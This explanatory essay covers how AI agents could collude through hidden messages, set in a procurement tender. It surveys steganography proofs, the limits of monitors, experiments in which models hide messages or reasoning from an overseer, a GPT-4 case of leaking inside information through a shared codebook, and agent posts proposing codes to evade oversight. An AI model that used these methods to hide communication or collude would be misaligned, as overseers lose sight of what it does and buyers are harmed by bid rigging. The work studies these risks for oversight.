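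Players can still use any signalling the game itself allows. A poker player can replace any of the 32 subsets of a five-card hand, so by the counting rule that choice can convey five bits, though the player may have to ruin a good hand to send them. Players can also signal by coughing or timing their messages.

In a market, the preparatory stage is the weakest point. Hidden messages at this stage are harmless in poker because nobody has cards to reveal yet. But A and B know their costs and stocks of salt long before the tender opens, so they could use the preparatory stage to share this information. Alwen and colleagues also object that bidders in some auctions can't realistically meet before they have private information, and that envelopes have no digital equivalent.

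Instead of removing the players' choices, Alwen and colleagues use a mediator, a relay that all the players' messages pass through. It adds its own randomness to each message, which destroys anything hidden there. The mediator resembles Desmedt's warden, but Alwen and colleagues also worked out what happens if it is corrupt. It can help the players collude, but the ordinary guarantees of privacy and correctness still hold. If the FCC had run its auctions this way, a dishonest official could have passed signals between bidders but could not have read the secret bids or falsified the result.

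This graceful failure depends on the players having each other's genuine public keys. Otherwise a corrupt mediator could give each player false keys and impersonate the others. In their 2008 version, Alwen and colleagues assumed that even a corrupt mediator would honestly announce everyone's keys to all the players once. They built protocols for two basic tasks, commitments and proofs, and later work extended the approach to any joint computation.

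Players can still abort here, and Alwen and colleagues treat this more carefully than Lepinski and colleagues did. A player can choose when to abort as well as whether to. If it can stop at any of seven steps or finish, it has eight options and can convey three bits. Alwen and colleagues considered assuming that nobody aborts, or ending all dealings after the first abort, but decided to allow aborts and include the step number in what other players may learn. A platform could also hold back the replies until a deadline and then report every failure in the same words, whichever step it happened at. B's agent would then learn at most one bit from a failed session.

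A mediator can replace one random number with another because honest users don't care which one they get. But it can't replace words in an offer this way, since a different word may change what A has promised to deliver.

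## Hidden messages in ordinary text

A supplier can promise to deliver the same salt on the same day in thousands of different wordings, and a platform can't reduce them all to one canonical form without giving up free text. An agent can therefore hide a message in its choice of words, much as it can in the order of a credential's fields. Text is a riskier hiding place than a random number, though, because honest writers have habits of wording, and an overseer can look for departures from them.

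### How far a text departs from honest writing

The cryptographer Christian Cachin defined a method of hiding messages as secure if an overseer cannot tell the distribution of message-carrying texts from that of innocent ones. *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* (Backes and Cachin, 2005) describes his model as the first to require this explicitly.

Let C(*x*) be the probability that an honest agent writes the text *x*, and S(*x*) the probability that an agent with a hidden message writes it. The divergence between the two, in bits, is

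D = Σ C(*x*) log₂ (C(*x*) / S(*x*)),

where the sum covers every text an honest agent might write. D is zero if both agents write each text equally often, and it grows as their habits differ. A scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero. The definition assumes an overseer that knows both distributions and has unlimited computing power.

The divergence D between honest and message-carrying texts limits what a monitor can catch. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm, so it passes every text that an honest agent might write, and let *m* be the share of message-carrying texts that it also passes. Reducing each text to the monitor's verdict, "pass" or "flag", can only discard information, so it can't increase the divergence. Honest texts pass with probability 1 and message-carrying texts with probability *m*, so the divergence between the verdicts is log₂(1/*m*). This can't exceed D, so if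 D is *e* bits, *m* is at least 2^−*e*.

With *e* = 0.1, the monitor misses at least 2^−0.1, or 93%, of the messages. It would miss exactly that share if 6.7% of an agent's notes contained a phrase no honest supplier would use and the rest matched honest notes.

The monitor's chances improve as the agent writes more notes. If the agent writes 100 independent notes, the divergences add up to 10 bits, and the floor falls to 2^−10, about 0.1%. In the example, that is the chance that the agent writes all 100 notes without using the telltale phrase.

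| Divergence per note | Least share missed after 1 note | After 100 notes | After 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 93% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01 bits | 99.3% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 bits | 99.9% | 93% | 50% |
| 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows why perfect security matters so much to a sender, because the operator learns nothing from each note and therefore nothing even from a hundred notes.

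A real monitor may do much worse than these floors. Suppose honest suppliers write "Tuesday or Thursday" 68% of the time and the reverse otherwise, while A's agent uses each order half the time to send random bits. The divergence is again about 0.1 bits, but because honest suppliers use both orders, a monitor that never raises a false alarm would never catch A's agent. An operator that tolerates some false alarms could flag any supplier with fewer than 59 Tuesday-first notes out of 100. It would then wrongly flag about 2% of honest suppliers and miss about 4% of those sending bits.

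The operator and the sender both need to know how honest suppliers write, and neither knows exactly. The operator has to estimate it from past notes, and one tender may supply only a handful. The sender has to imitate it, including the way one note follows from another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods of hiding messages in text and finds that the field has moved from rules of thumb towards methods with security proofs. These proofs don't cover the software that implements the methods. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that detected theoretically secure methods by the statistical traces their implementations left.

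### What the partner has and the overseer lacks

Suppose the agents of A and B share no information that the operator lacks. For perfect security, notes that mean "A wins" and notes that mean "B wins" must each follow the same distribution as innocent notes, because the operator may be looking for either message. The two kinds of note then have the same distribution, so neither the operator nor B's agent can tell them apart.

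A one-time pad solves this. Suppose honest suppliers use each order of the weekdays half the time, and the two agents share a secret list of coin tosses. On heads, A's agent uses the order that stands for its bit, and on tails it uses the other order. Both orders are then equally likely whatever the message, and only an agent with the list can undo the reversals. Each toss can be used for only one bit, so the list eventually runs out.

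A secret convention shared between agents gives weaker protection than a shared one-time pad. If agents hide messages in the order in which they list the weekdays, an operator that learns what the order means can read every note it has kept. Knowing how a one-time pad works doesn't help the operator read the messages without the pad itself.

Partners may also need the same language model, because in some schemes the receiver has to reproduce the probabilities the sender's model used to choose each word. Motwani and colleagues say such partners must also agree on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Yan and colleagues report a shift towards methods that work when the partners have different models or can't see the probabilities.

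Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), considered an overseer with realistic rather than unlimited computing power. The overseer chooses hidden messages and receives either texts that carry them or ordinary texts. A scheme is secure if no feasible computation can tell which it received noticeably better than chance. Under this definition, a short secret key can protect many messages, provided that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To send a bit, the sender drafts ordinary texts until the key assigns that bit to one of them, which takes two drafts on average.

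Hopper and colleagues warn that the source of ordinary text is the weakest point of all their constructions. It has to supply fresh, independent drafts from the same point in a conversation. A person who has just written one reply can't write a second as if the first had never existed, but software can rerun a language model from that point as often as needed. The drafts must still resemble what honest suppliers post, which becomes easier as more honest suppliers use language models to write their notes.

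### Published keys instead of a shared secret

Two agents that have never met share no secret key. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson described how to hide communication using public keys, and wrote that most people thought this was impossible. Von Ahn and Hopper later supplied formal definitions and proofs in *Public-Key Steganography* (2004).

In their basic scheme, the sender encrypts the hidden message with the receiver's public key, in a way that makes the output look like a series of coin tosses. A public rule converts any text into bits, and the sender drafts ordinary texts and posts those whose bits match the encrypted message. Anyone can apply the rule and recover the bits, but honest texts also yield bits that look like coin tosses. Only the holder of the private key can turn the bits into a message. The argument from the previous section still holds, because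 the scheme's security depends on problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time, and an overseer with unlimited computing power could still detect it.

Von Ahn and Hopper worried that publishing a key might itself look suspicious. They thought the most likely solution was a global directory that publishes everyone's keys anyway, and an identity directory for AI agents would be one. The sender needs an encryption key, so a directory that lists only signing keys would not be enough. But the city has to publish an encryption key so that suppliers can seal their bids. A's agent could use that key to leak A's lowest price to the city's agent, in notes that A reads and approves.

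Signing keys also help the receiver avoid detection. An overseer who suspects B's agent might send it texts containing hidden instructions to see whether it reacts. Von Ahn and Hopper therefore have the sender sign the hidden message before encrypting it, so the receiver can ignore anything its partner did not sign. Backes and Cachin object that the receiver then has to know who the sender is, which makes the scheme less useful between strangers. This objection is much weaker on a platform that authenticates every agent.

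Schroeder de Witt (2026) generalizes from this in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, arguing that once agents can authenticate each other, auditors can no longer test for a hidden channel by posing as collaborators, as they often do. This seems a little too strong, because a regulator that had persuaded B to cooperate could run the test through B's own agent, with B's genuine keys. But an auditor without an insider's help would lose a useful test.

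There are several reasons to doubt that agents could use public-key methods in a salt tender. One is that, although public keys remove the need for a shared secret, both agents must still use the same rule for turning text into bits and the same kind of encryption. A directory of keys supplies neither, though published software could supply both.

The receiver also has to know that there is something to look for. Two agents who don't want to rely on a published encryption key can each hide a number in ordinary messages and compute a shared secret key from the two numbers. Von Ahn and Hopper note that the receiver then needs a one-bit alert that an exchange is under way. This may not be much of an obstacle, because the agents could assume that an exchange is happening and check at the end whether they arrived at the same key.

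Length is probably a greater obstacle. In von Ahn and Hopper's key exchange, each text carries one hidden bit, and each agent has to send almost as many bits as a large prime number contains. With a prime of 2,048 bits, a common size, each agent has to send 2,047 texts. A "text" can be as short as a sentence with enough possible variations, and Backes and Cachin found a way to hide more bits in each. Even so, a two-hour tender with a dozen notes has too few texts. Two suppliers that deal with each other all year might send enough, and they would need to exchange a key only once.

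The overseer may also change texts, not just read them. Von Ahn and Hopper describe an attack on their own signed scheme in which the overseer replaces one text with another that yields the same bit. If the receiver still reacts, the overseer knows that the sender was hiding something. They also designed a scheme that resists this attack under an idealised model of hash functions, and *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security* later achieved the same resistance without that model. These schemes protect only against detection, so an overseer that rewrites every text can still destroy the message without learning that it was there.

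Schroeder de Witt argues that these channels can be harmful even when their capacity is small. If two agents both know which fact would do the most damage (for example, whether A intends to bid at all), they don't have to use any bits to specify it, and one bit may be enough to convey the answer. A low capacity still protects information whose value is spread over many bits, such as A's customer list. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments and leaves open how often agents would find the damaging fact by themselves.

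### Following a code that someone supplies

All these proofs concern programs that run a fixed algorithm. Researchers have also measured what language models can do when simply told to hide a message.

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 could correctly encode and decode text 92% of the time with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 54% of the time with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. When two copies also had to get the message past an overseer, they succeeded about 26% of the time. GPT-4 could perform proper encryption only with a code interpreter. Many agents can now run code, which is a reason to treat tests of unaided models as underestimates.

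In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues found that models could pass hidden messages when told to, according to a brief summary in Karpov's *NEST* (2026). They found less evidence that models could do hidden reasoning, where the text conceals the steps towards an answer. Karpov tested these two abilities separately on newer models.

In the simpler test, each of 34 models had to answer a harmless question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and hide a given series of numbers in the answer using a supplied code. Many models scored close to zero. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, hid a series of four digits correctly 54% of the time and never hid sixteen correctly. When every number had a single digit, it hid eight of them correctly every time. A monitor that knew the question but not the code flagged about one in a hundred of those answers. The series were regular, such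 as 1 to 8, so hiding an arbitrary price might be harder.

A model may score low because it refuses the task rather than because it can't do it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did worse than the older GPT-4.1, but they also refused more often. GPT-5.2 refused and then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials.

In the harder test, five models had to solve a mathematical problem or a maze while appearing to discuss something else. Karpov counted a success only if the answer was right, the monitor did not detect the hidden reasoning, and the same model failed the problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. No combination of model and problem type had a success rate above 11%, and most had no successes. In direct comparisons, there were 128 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved after writing full stops but failed to solve covertly, and none for which the reverse was true.

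Karpov concludes that overseers do not yet need to guard against models that reason covertly on instruction. This is reassuring for an overseer that reads an agent's reasoning, but it has little bearing on collusion between suppliers, because Karpov switched off the models' internal reasoning. A supplier's agent would normally be able to reason before it writes, so it could work out the losing bid first and hide only the result, as in the simpler test. The experiments also involved no training and only a few kinds of code.

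Tailor and colleagues let three smaller models reason before answering. For each answer, they gave the model a phrase of up to 20 characters, an ordinary request such as one for travel advice, and one of six coding rules. The model had to hide the phrase in its answer, and a second copy of the model, which knew the rule, tried to recover the phrase. Each model wrote 2,400 answers. The copies recovered 53% of the phrases for GPT-5.4-mini, 59% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Four freely chosen letters can carry 18.8 bits, more than the 16 bits that the salt bidders needed.

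These rates measure communication but not how well it was concealed. Some answers contained the coded phrase as a visible string of letters and digits, which an operator would easily notice. Others hid it in prose so stilted that a human reader might become suspicious.

Tailor and colleagues found that some attempts failed for mundane reasons. One rule placed a letter of the phrase in every other sentence, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of 400 answers. Some successful decoding was probably guesswork. When the researchers altered one letter of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only 4 times, probably because it was filling in a likely phrase from partial evidence. Such guessing would help with words but not with prices, where every digit is plausible.

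### Inventing a code

The rules in that experiment often left the models to work out part of the method. A rule might require the model to turn the phrase into ones and zeros without explaining how to put those digits into travel advice. Tailor and colleagues found 706 answers from which they could reconstruct the phrase using the lengths or first letters of words, although the rule had mentioned neither. Gemini wrote 675 of these answers.

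The researchers developed these checks after looking at the answers, so they risked finding patterns by chance. To test for this, they searched 1,500 of the texts for unrelated phrases and found none. The match still doesn't prove that Gemini chose the pattern deliberately. But a copy of Gemini recovered the phrase from 331 of the 400 answers under the binary rule, and the original checks had found no written-out ones and zeros in any of them.

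Another 946 successful recoveries across the three models remain unexplained. The decoder returned the right phrase, but the phrase didn't appear openly and none of the researchers' checks could reconstruct it. Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses. Others may come from codes that the researchers failed to recognise even though they knew both the phrase and the rule, an advantage the operator of a salt platform would not have.

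In an older case, a model built a code from shared knowledge instead of a supplied rule. Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 inside information about companies and repeatedly told it not to reveal this. GPT-4 refused to give a user advice based on the information until the researchers supplied knowledge that the model and the user shared but the overseer supposedly lacked. It then used that knowledge as a codebook to pass on the inside information. This was a qualitative demonstration in one scenario, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

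### Agreeing on a code without prior contact

An agent that invents a code can communicate with it only if its partner arrives at the same one. Motwani and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-4 to choose a coding scheme that another copy would also choose. The copies agreed about 56% of the time on a simple scheme and 16% of the time on a complex one.

Tailor and colleagues provide newer evidence. Their decoders knew the encoding rule but not how the writer had filled the gap it left. They gave three models the same 158 answers, each with a phrase encoded in its word lengths. Gemini, which had written 153 of the answers, recovered 157 phrases, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A common model may therefore serve as a shared resource even if nobody intended it to, and rival suppliers could easily rent the same one.

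Skill also explains part of the gap. For another set of 72 texts by Gemini, the researchers told the other two models how to extract the hidden symbols. Claude's successes rose from 5 to 57, which suggests that its main problem had been not knowing the method. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 to 30, so extraction itself was difficult for that model.

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that whether copies of a model share a code before any contact depends on the sentences they have to use. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather, and the copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A new receiver got every value right without practice when the sender used that order. If the researchers gave the sender a conflicting order, the receiver got every value wrong until feedback corrected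 it. Sentences about compass directions worked less reliably, because receivers made mistakes at first even though copies asked separately had agreed completely on how to match them.

In another experiment, the agents had no obvious order to rely on. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential while it wrote summaries of an unrelated public report. Its partner read the summaries and had to decide which connection to block. After each of 60 rounds, both learned whether the partner had chosen correctly, and the first agent also saw the choice. Sol agents' accuracy rose from near the 25% expected from guessing to 98.8%, although a monitor checked every summary. A receiver that had not seen the earlier rounds scored 26% on the same final summaries.

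Other models were less successful as senders. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at chance level, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, and the monitor blocked most of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The successful pairs had a fixed list of four possible secrets, a shared reward, and quick feedback over dozens of rounds, conditions that two salt suppliers might lack.

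## Codes and recognition signs that nobody designed

The Sol agents that learned to point out a malicious connection had no codebook. They developed a code because both gained when the receiver guessed right. A convention that agents reach through training or interaction, without a designer, is an emergent code. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used what is now called a Lewis signalling game to show how such a convention can persist without any agreement.

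### Two states and two signals

Suppose A's stock of salt is either high or low, with equal probability, and only A's agent knows which. A's agent posts a delivery note that lists Tuesday and Thursday in either order. B's agent reads the note and guesses whether the stock is high or low. Both agents score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| | Tuesday first means | Thursday first means |
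|---|---|---|
| Mapping 1 | High stock | Low stock |
| Mapping 2 | Low stock | High stock |

If both agents use the same mapping, they score 1 every time. If one agent switches to the other mapping, every guess is wrong, and if it starts choosing at random, half are wrong. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, so each mapping is stable, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. Denamganaï notes that any convention both sides follow is an equilibrium in games like this.

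The two agents can also get stuck without a code. If A's agent orders the weekdays at random and B's agent always guesses "high", B's agent is right half the time, and again neither can do better by changing alone.

An outsider who sees only the notes will find Tuesday first about half the time in all three cases, so they can't tell from any number of notes which mapping the agents use, or whether they use one. The outsider can learn much more by also seeing B's guesses. If the guesses are evenly split and match the order of the weekdays in all ten rounds, under either mapping, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 512. It would also help a little if the two states weren't equally common. If A's stock is low only a fifth of the time, the rarer order probably means "low", but the outsider has to know how often stock is low and already suspect a code.

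Agents can find a mapping by repeating whatever has worked. At first both choose at random. Suppose A's agent happens to put Tuesday first a few times when stock is high, and B's agent guesses correctly. A's agent then puts Tuesday first more often when stock is high, and B's agent becomes more likely to read it that way. Each success makes the next more likely. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that a simple form of this learning reaches one of the two mappings with probability 1 when the states are equally likely.

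### What agents learned in training

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a guard takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can switch the bulb on or off, and can announce that everyone has been in the room. All the prisoners go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false. The bulb carries one bit, and the networks had to learn from reward alone what on and off should mean.

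The researchers compared two ways of training. In one, each network treated its message as just another action and learned from the score. In the other, corrections passed back through the message during training, so the sender learned how a different message would have helped the receiver. Networks learned faster the second way. With four prisoners, separate networks trained the first way did no better than networks with no bulb, so a shared reward was not always enough to produce a code, even in a game with one bit and four players.

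In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) had pairs of networks communicate about photographs. One network received two pictures, was told which was the target and sent a single symbol to the other, which received the same two pictures and had to pick the target. The pairs became almost perfect at this, but their symbols did not necessarily mean what a person would expect. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that the networks' internal descriptions of the pictures matched each other closely without capturing what the objects were. An overseer who decided that one symbol meant "dog" could have been wrong even while the networks used it successfully. Lazaridou and colleagues brought the symbols closer to human words by also training the sender to label pictures.

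Codes can also move to another channel when an overseer closes one. In OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents in a simple simulated world learned to guide each other with physical actions when they could not exchange text.

Agents can succeed at a task without communicating, and one agent can send informative messages that another ignores. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) therefore splits communication into two parts. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or what it is about to do. Positive listening means that another agent would behave differently if it received a particular message than if it received none. In the salt example, A's agent signals positively if it tends to put Tuesday first when stock is high. B's agent listens positively only if the order changes its guess.

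Agents can learn to send informative messages that no other agent uses. If a network computes its price and its message from the same internal values, the message may predict the price by accident. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) makes the general point that a receiver can ignore even very informative messages. An overseer who finds a pattern in A's notes therefore has reason to look at B's behaviour, but does not yet have evidence of a working code.

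Positive listening does not prove collusion either. If A's agent writes that it has sold out and B's agent raises its price, B's agent has shown positive listening, but to a message in plain English. Denamganaï's test for private codes therefore checks whether an uninvolved agent would react the same way.

### Shorthand, dialect and concealment

Agents that already speak English can drift away from it, and a message that an overseer cannot follow is not proof that they meant to exclude anyone. They may be saving words, or they may have developed a dialect from shared experience that outsiders find hard to follow, like the talk in an operating theatre. They may also have chosen a code because the overseer cannot read it.

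Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, deliberately produced the first kind. They invented a cube-shaped alien patient, the Veyru, so that models could not rely on medical knowledge. One agent saw the symptoms and could treat the patient, and the other had the list of treatments. Each character they sent used up one second of the round. The agents kept writing English when rounds lasted 2,000 seconds, but at 150 seconds they often developed a clipped language that people could not read, provided they could also discuss their performance between rounds in a separate, unlimited channel.

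The researchers measured the change by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model, here one trained mainly on English, predicts a text. Average perplexity was about 320 with the large budget and no discussion, and about 1,700 with the small budget and discussion. The tests covered GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, with ten runs of fifteen rounds in each setting. Agents could also understand combinations they had never used before, so they had learned something like a grammar and not just a list of abbreviations.

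Nobody in this experiment had a reason to hide anything, but the language was still unreadable. However, when the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions that defined the terms, the newcomer learned the language from those examples. Even weaker models that had failed to invent a language could learn one this way. An overseer with the same records could probably substitute its own model for the newcomer and ask it to translate.

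Some developers want such languages. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a method in which agents create compact notations for reasoning and keep those that give correct answers in fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The method does not require the notations to be readable by people.

There is also some evidence that agents propose codes to avoid oversight. Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They used simple rules to pick out about 6,000 posts and a language model to narrow these to 518. Of the 518, 166 were about saving tokens, 106 proposed new natural languages and 59 were about evading oversight. Some of those 59 were fairly sophisticated and hid messages in ordinary text.

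Proposing a code does not show that anyone used it, and publishing the proposal makes the code much less secret. Beltoft and colleagues found that other models could learn each of the languages from its description alone, so an overseer's model could too. A Moltbook agent that wanted to keep a code secret would have to keep some shared resource, such as a key, out of the published description.

### What Emergence measured

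In September 2026, several news outlets reported that AI agents had invented a secret language. Their source was *Emergence World 2*, a report by Emergence, an AI company in New York. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) gives the most detailed press account. Emergence ran eight simulated worlds for 16 days, with ten agents in each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed them. The agents had over 120 tools and access to real news, and nobody had told them to invent words.

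Emergence measured the share of messages that its researchers could not understand. Within the first days, it approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and passed 40% in the Claude world. The share reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% almost throughout in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

Emergence also counted how often agents used particular expressions. In the GPT world, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean that a signal was verifiably absent and that its absence counted as evidence. In the Claude world, agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean putting one's own name to a claim. In the mixed world, they used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check to settle a dispute.

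A catchphrase can spread through a whole population of agents without hiding anything. The most repeated phrase, a warning that "the ledger remembers" what an agent does, appeared about 5,000 times. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) attributes it to Mistral agents, whose messages people could nearly always follow.

Neither measurement shows secrecy, because whether a researcher understands a message depends on what the researcher knows. One of the phrases that drew most attention included "demurrage", a real term for a charge on holding money or goods. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) points out that "a paper that ate three cold hands" makes sense to anyone who has learned that "cold" refers to independent review. Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for twenty years, writes in *Sharp transition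 towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that the agents have not been shown to hide their conversations deliberately or to have invented an entirely new language. Some of their messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that had no clear referent and may have contained nothing to decode.

The word "secret" therefore came from the headlines. Euronews titled its article *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), but the article's summary mentions only shorthand, new meanings and unintelligible messages. According to Wallstreetcn's summary (2026) of a Bloomberg report, the agents did apparently try to conceal some of what they were doing, but the summary does not link this to the language.

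In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two agents to bargain but did not reward them for using grammatical English. The agents began producing repetitive strings, and the researchers changed the training to keep the output readable. According to SmarterArticles, many outlets wrongly reported that engineers had shut down a machine with a secret language.

The Emergence figures are also hard to generalise from. Emergence ran each world once, so the difference between Gemini's 55% and Mistral's 5% may partly reflect chance. In late September, Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts others would need to check its judgments.

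Still, we should expect some shared slang. In 2006, Baronchelli and colleagues used a simple model to show that a population can settle on one name for a thing through chance meetings between pairs, without a leader. Centola and Baronchelli saw the same happen in 2015 among people rewarded for giving the same name to a face, and a later study found it among language models. Quadir reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that the later study also found tipping points, where a population switches to a different convention. On a trading platform, a few committed agents might therefore be enough to change what a phrase means to everyone else.

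Slang from a shared history can also serve as a recognition sign. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that agents adopted less of it when different models mixed. An agent that uses the GPT world's slang fluently has probably spent time there or read its transcripts.

### The secret handshake and its mimics

The economist Arthur Robson studied recognition signs of this kind in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990). Imagine many suppliers' agents that meet in random pairs. Each can hold its price high or undercut the other, and companies gradually copy whichever agents earn most. The payoffs to one agent are:

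| | The other holds | The other undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| It holds | 3 | 0 |
| It undercuts | 5 | 1 |

At first every agent undercuts and earns 1 per meeting. Then a few agents appear that open each meeting with a meaningless sign, such as a double space. They hold the price with anyone who gives the same sign and undercut everyone else. If they make up a tenth of the population, they earn 3 in a tenth of their meetings and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. The sign, which Robson called a secret handshake, lets cooperation spread in a population where a lone cooperator would earn nothing.

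But an agent gives up nothing by copying the sign. A mimic gives the handshake and then undercuts the other agent. If a tenth of the population are honest handshakers, a mimic earns 5 in a tenth of its meetings and 1 in the rest, or 1.4 on average. As mimics multiply, honest handshakers meet them more often and earn 0 each time. Once mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, the handshakers earn less than agents that ignore the sign, and cooperation collapses.

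Robson found that a handshake can last if cheating a partner earns less than cooperating. Suppose undercutting an agent that holds its price earned 2 instead of 5. A mimic would then earn less from a handshaker than it could by cooperating, and rare mimics would die out.

Bid rigging usually resembles the first game. If B's agent gives the sign and learns that A will bid £72,000, it can bid £71,000 and win the contract. A regulator could also mimic the sign to see who responds. Colluders therefore have good reason to want an identity that others can't copy. A certified key gives B such an identity and lets A refuse to deal with B after a betrayal, but A still can't know from the key whether B will keep to the agreement this time.

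### Programs that read each other

An agent could avoid mimics by checking the other side's decision rule instead of a sign. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes this approach. Two players each submit a program that plays once for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. For example, both players could submit a program that holds the price if the other program is identical to it and undercuts otherwise.

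The two programs' texts match, so both earn 3. If B's owner changes its program to undercut, the texts no longer match, so A's program undercuts too and B earns 1. Neither owner gains by changing only its own program, so cooperation is stable even though the programs meet only once. A mimic fails because a program with the same text also behaves the same way.

This version is fragile because two equivalent programs would undercut each other if one had an extra space or a different variable name. Later researchers had programs predict each other's behavior instead of comparing their texts. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld (2019), the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but the chain ends after about twenty steps on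 average, always in cooperation. A program that always undercuts gets cooperation only 5% of the time.

Language-model agents fit this theory poorly because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, their instructions and some randomness, and would be hard to predict even after reading all of that. But attestation could give them something close to Tennenholtz's comparison. If A's agent and B's agent each present a trustworthy hash of their model and system prompt, they can check whether their models and prompts are identical. Rival suppliers' prompts would normally differ, if only because each contains its own price floor, so the suppliers would have to put the shared rules in a separate part that they could attest on its own. An overseer could also inspect these rules if it could see the text behind the hash.

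### Whether models recognise their own kind

Without attestation, an agent might try to recognise a copy of itself from its writing. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to distinguish their own summaries of news articles from those written by people and other models. GPT-4 was correct about 73% of the time, and two weaker models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples.

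Models did worse on other tests. Davidson and colleagues (2024) had models write questions whose answers should reveal which model wrote them, then pick out their own answer from several. The models mostly chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models to identify the author of a text. Only four ever named themselves, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models strongly favoured GPT and Claude as answers. Those ten models are now more than a year old, and training can clearly teach self-recognition, so these results offer little reassurance about current agents.

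Copies of a model may not need to recognise each other. If they share habits, as the Sol agents did when matching weather to values, each can try the code it finds most obvious and check whether its partner responds.

### Traits that pass between related models

A common origin can also work like a key during training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a strong liking for owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to over 60%. Numbers from a model without the preference had no such effect. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way.

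The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different bases, and the researchers gave a mathematical reason. If both models start from the same parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and training shifts the first model's parameters by a small amount *d*, its output changes by approximately *Jd*, where *J* records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. A small training step that brings the copy's output closer to the first model's shifts the copy's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that shift and *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The copy therefore never moves away from the first model's new trait, even when the training text has nothing to do with it. If the copy starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and the argument fails.

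The proof covers only one small training step, and the effect depends on training. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the preference did not pass on. B's agent would therefore not pick up a trait this way by reading A's notes during a tender. The risk arises if B later trains its model on logs that contain those notes and both suppliers started from the same base model. Unlike a secret key, a base model may be available to everyone. An overseer with access to it could train its own copy on the suspect text and look for changes, but would have to know which traits to test for.

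### Whether reward pressure is enough

According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' summary, Mathew and colleagues (2025) found that badly specified rewards can lead language models to hide messages. If plain messages lead to a penalty and hidden ones don't, learning from reward will favour hidden ones whenever the agents happen to try them. This alone doesn't show that all agents under commercial pressure will eventually develop hidden codes.

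That last condition is easy to meet in a laboratory but harder in a market. Rival suppliers usually rent models that someone else trained, and nothing adjusts the wording of A's agent to increase B's profit. Even with a shared reward, the separate networks in the four-prisoner riddle learned nothing useful. In *GlossoGen*, pressure to be brief did not produce a new language unless the agents also had a place to discuss one. The agents had no monitor to evade, so the experiment is evidence about inventing a language rather than concealing one.

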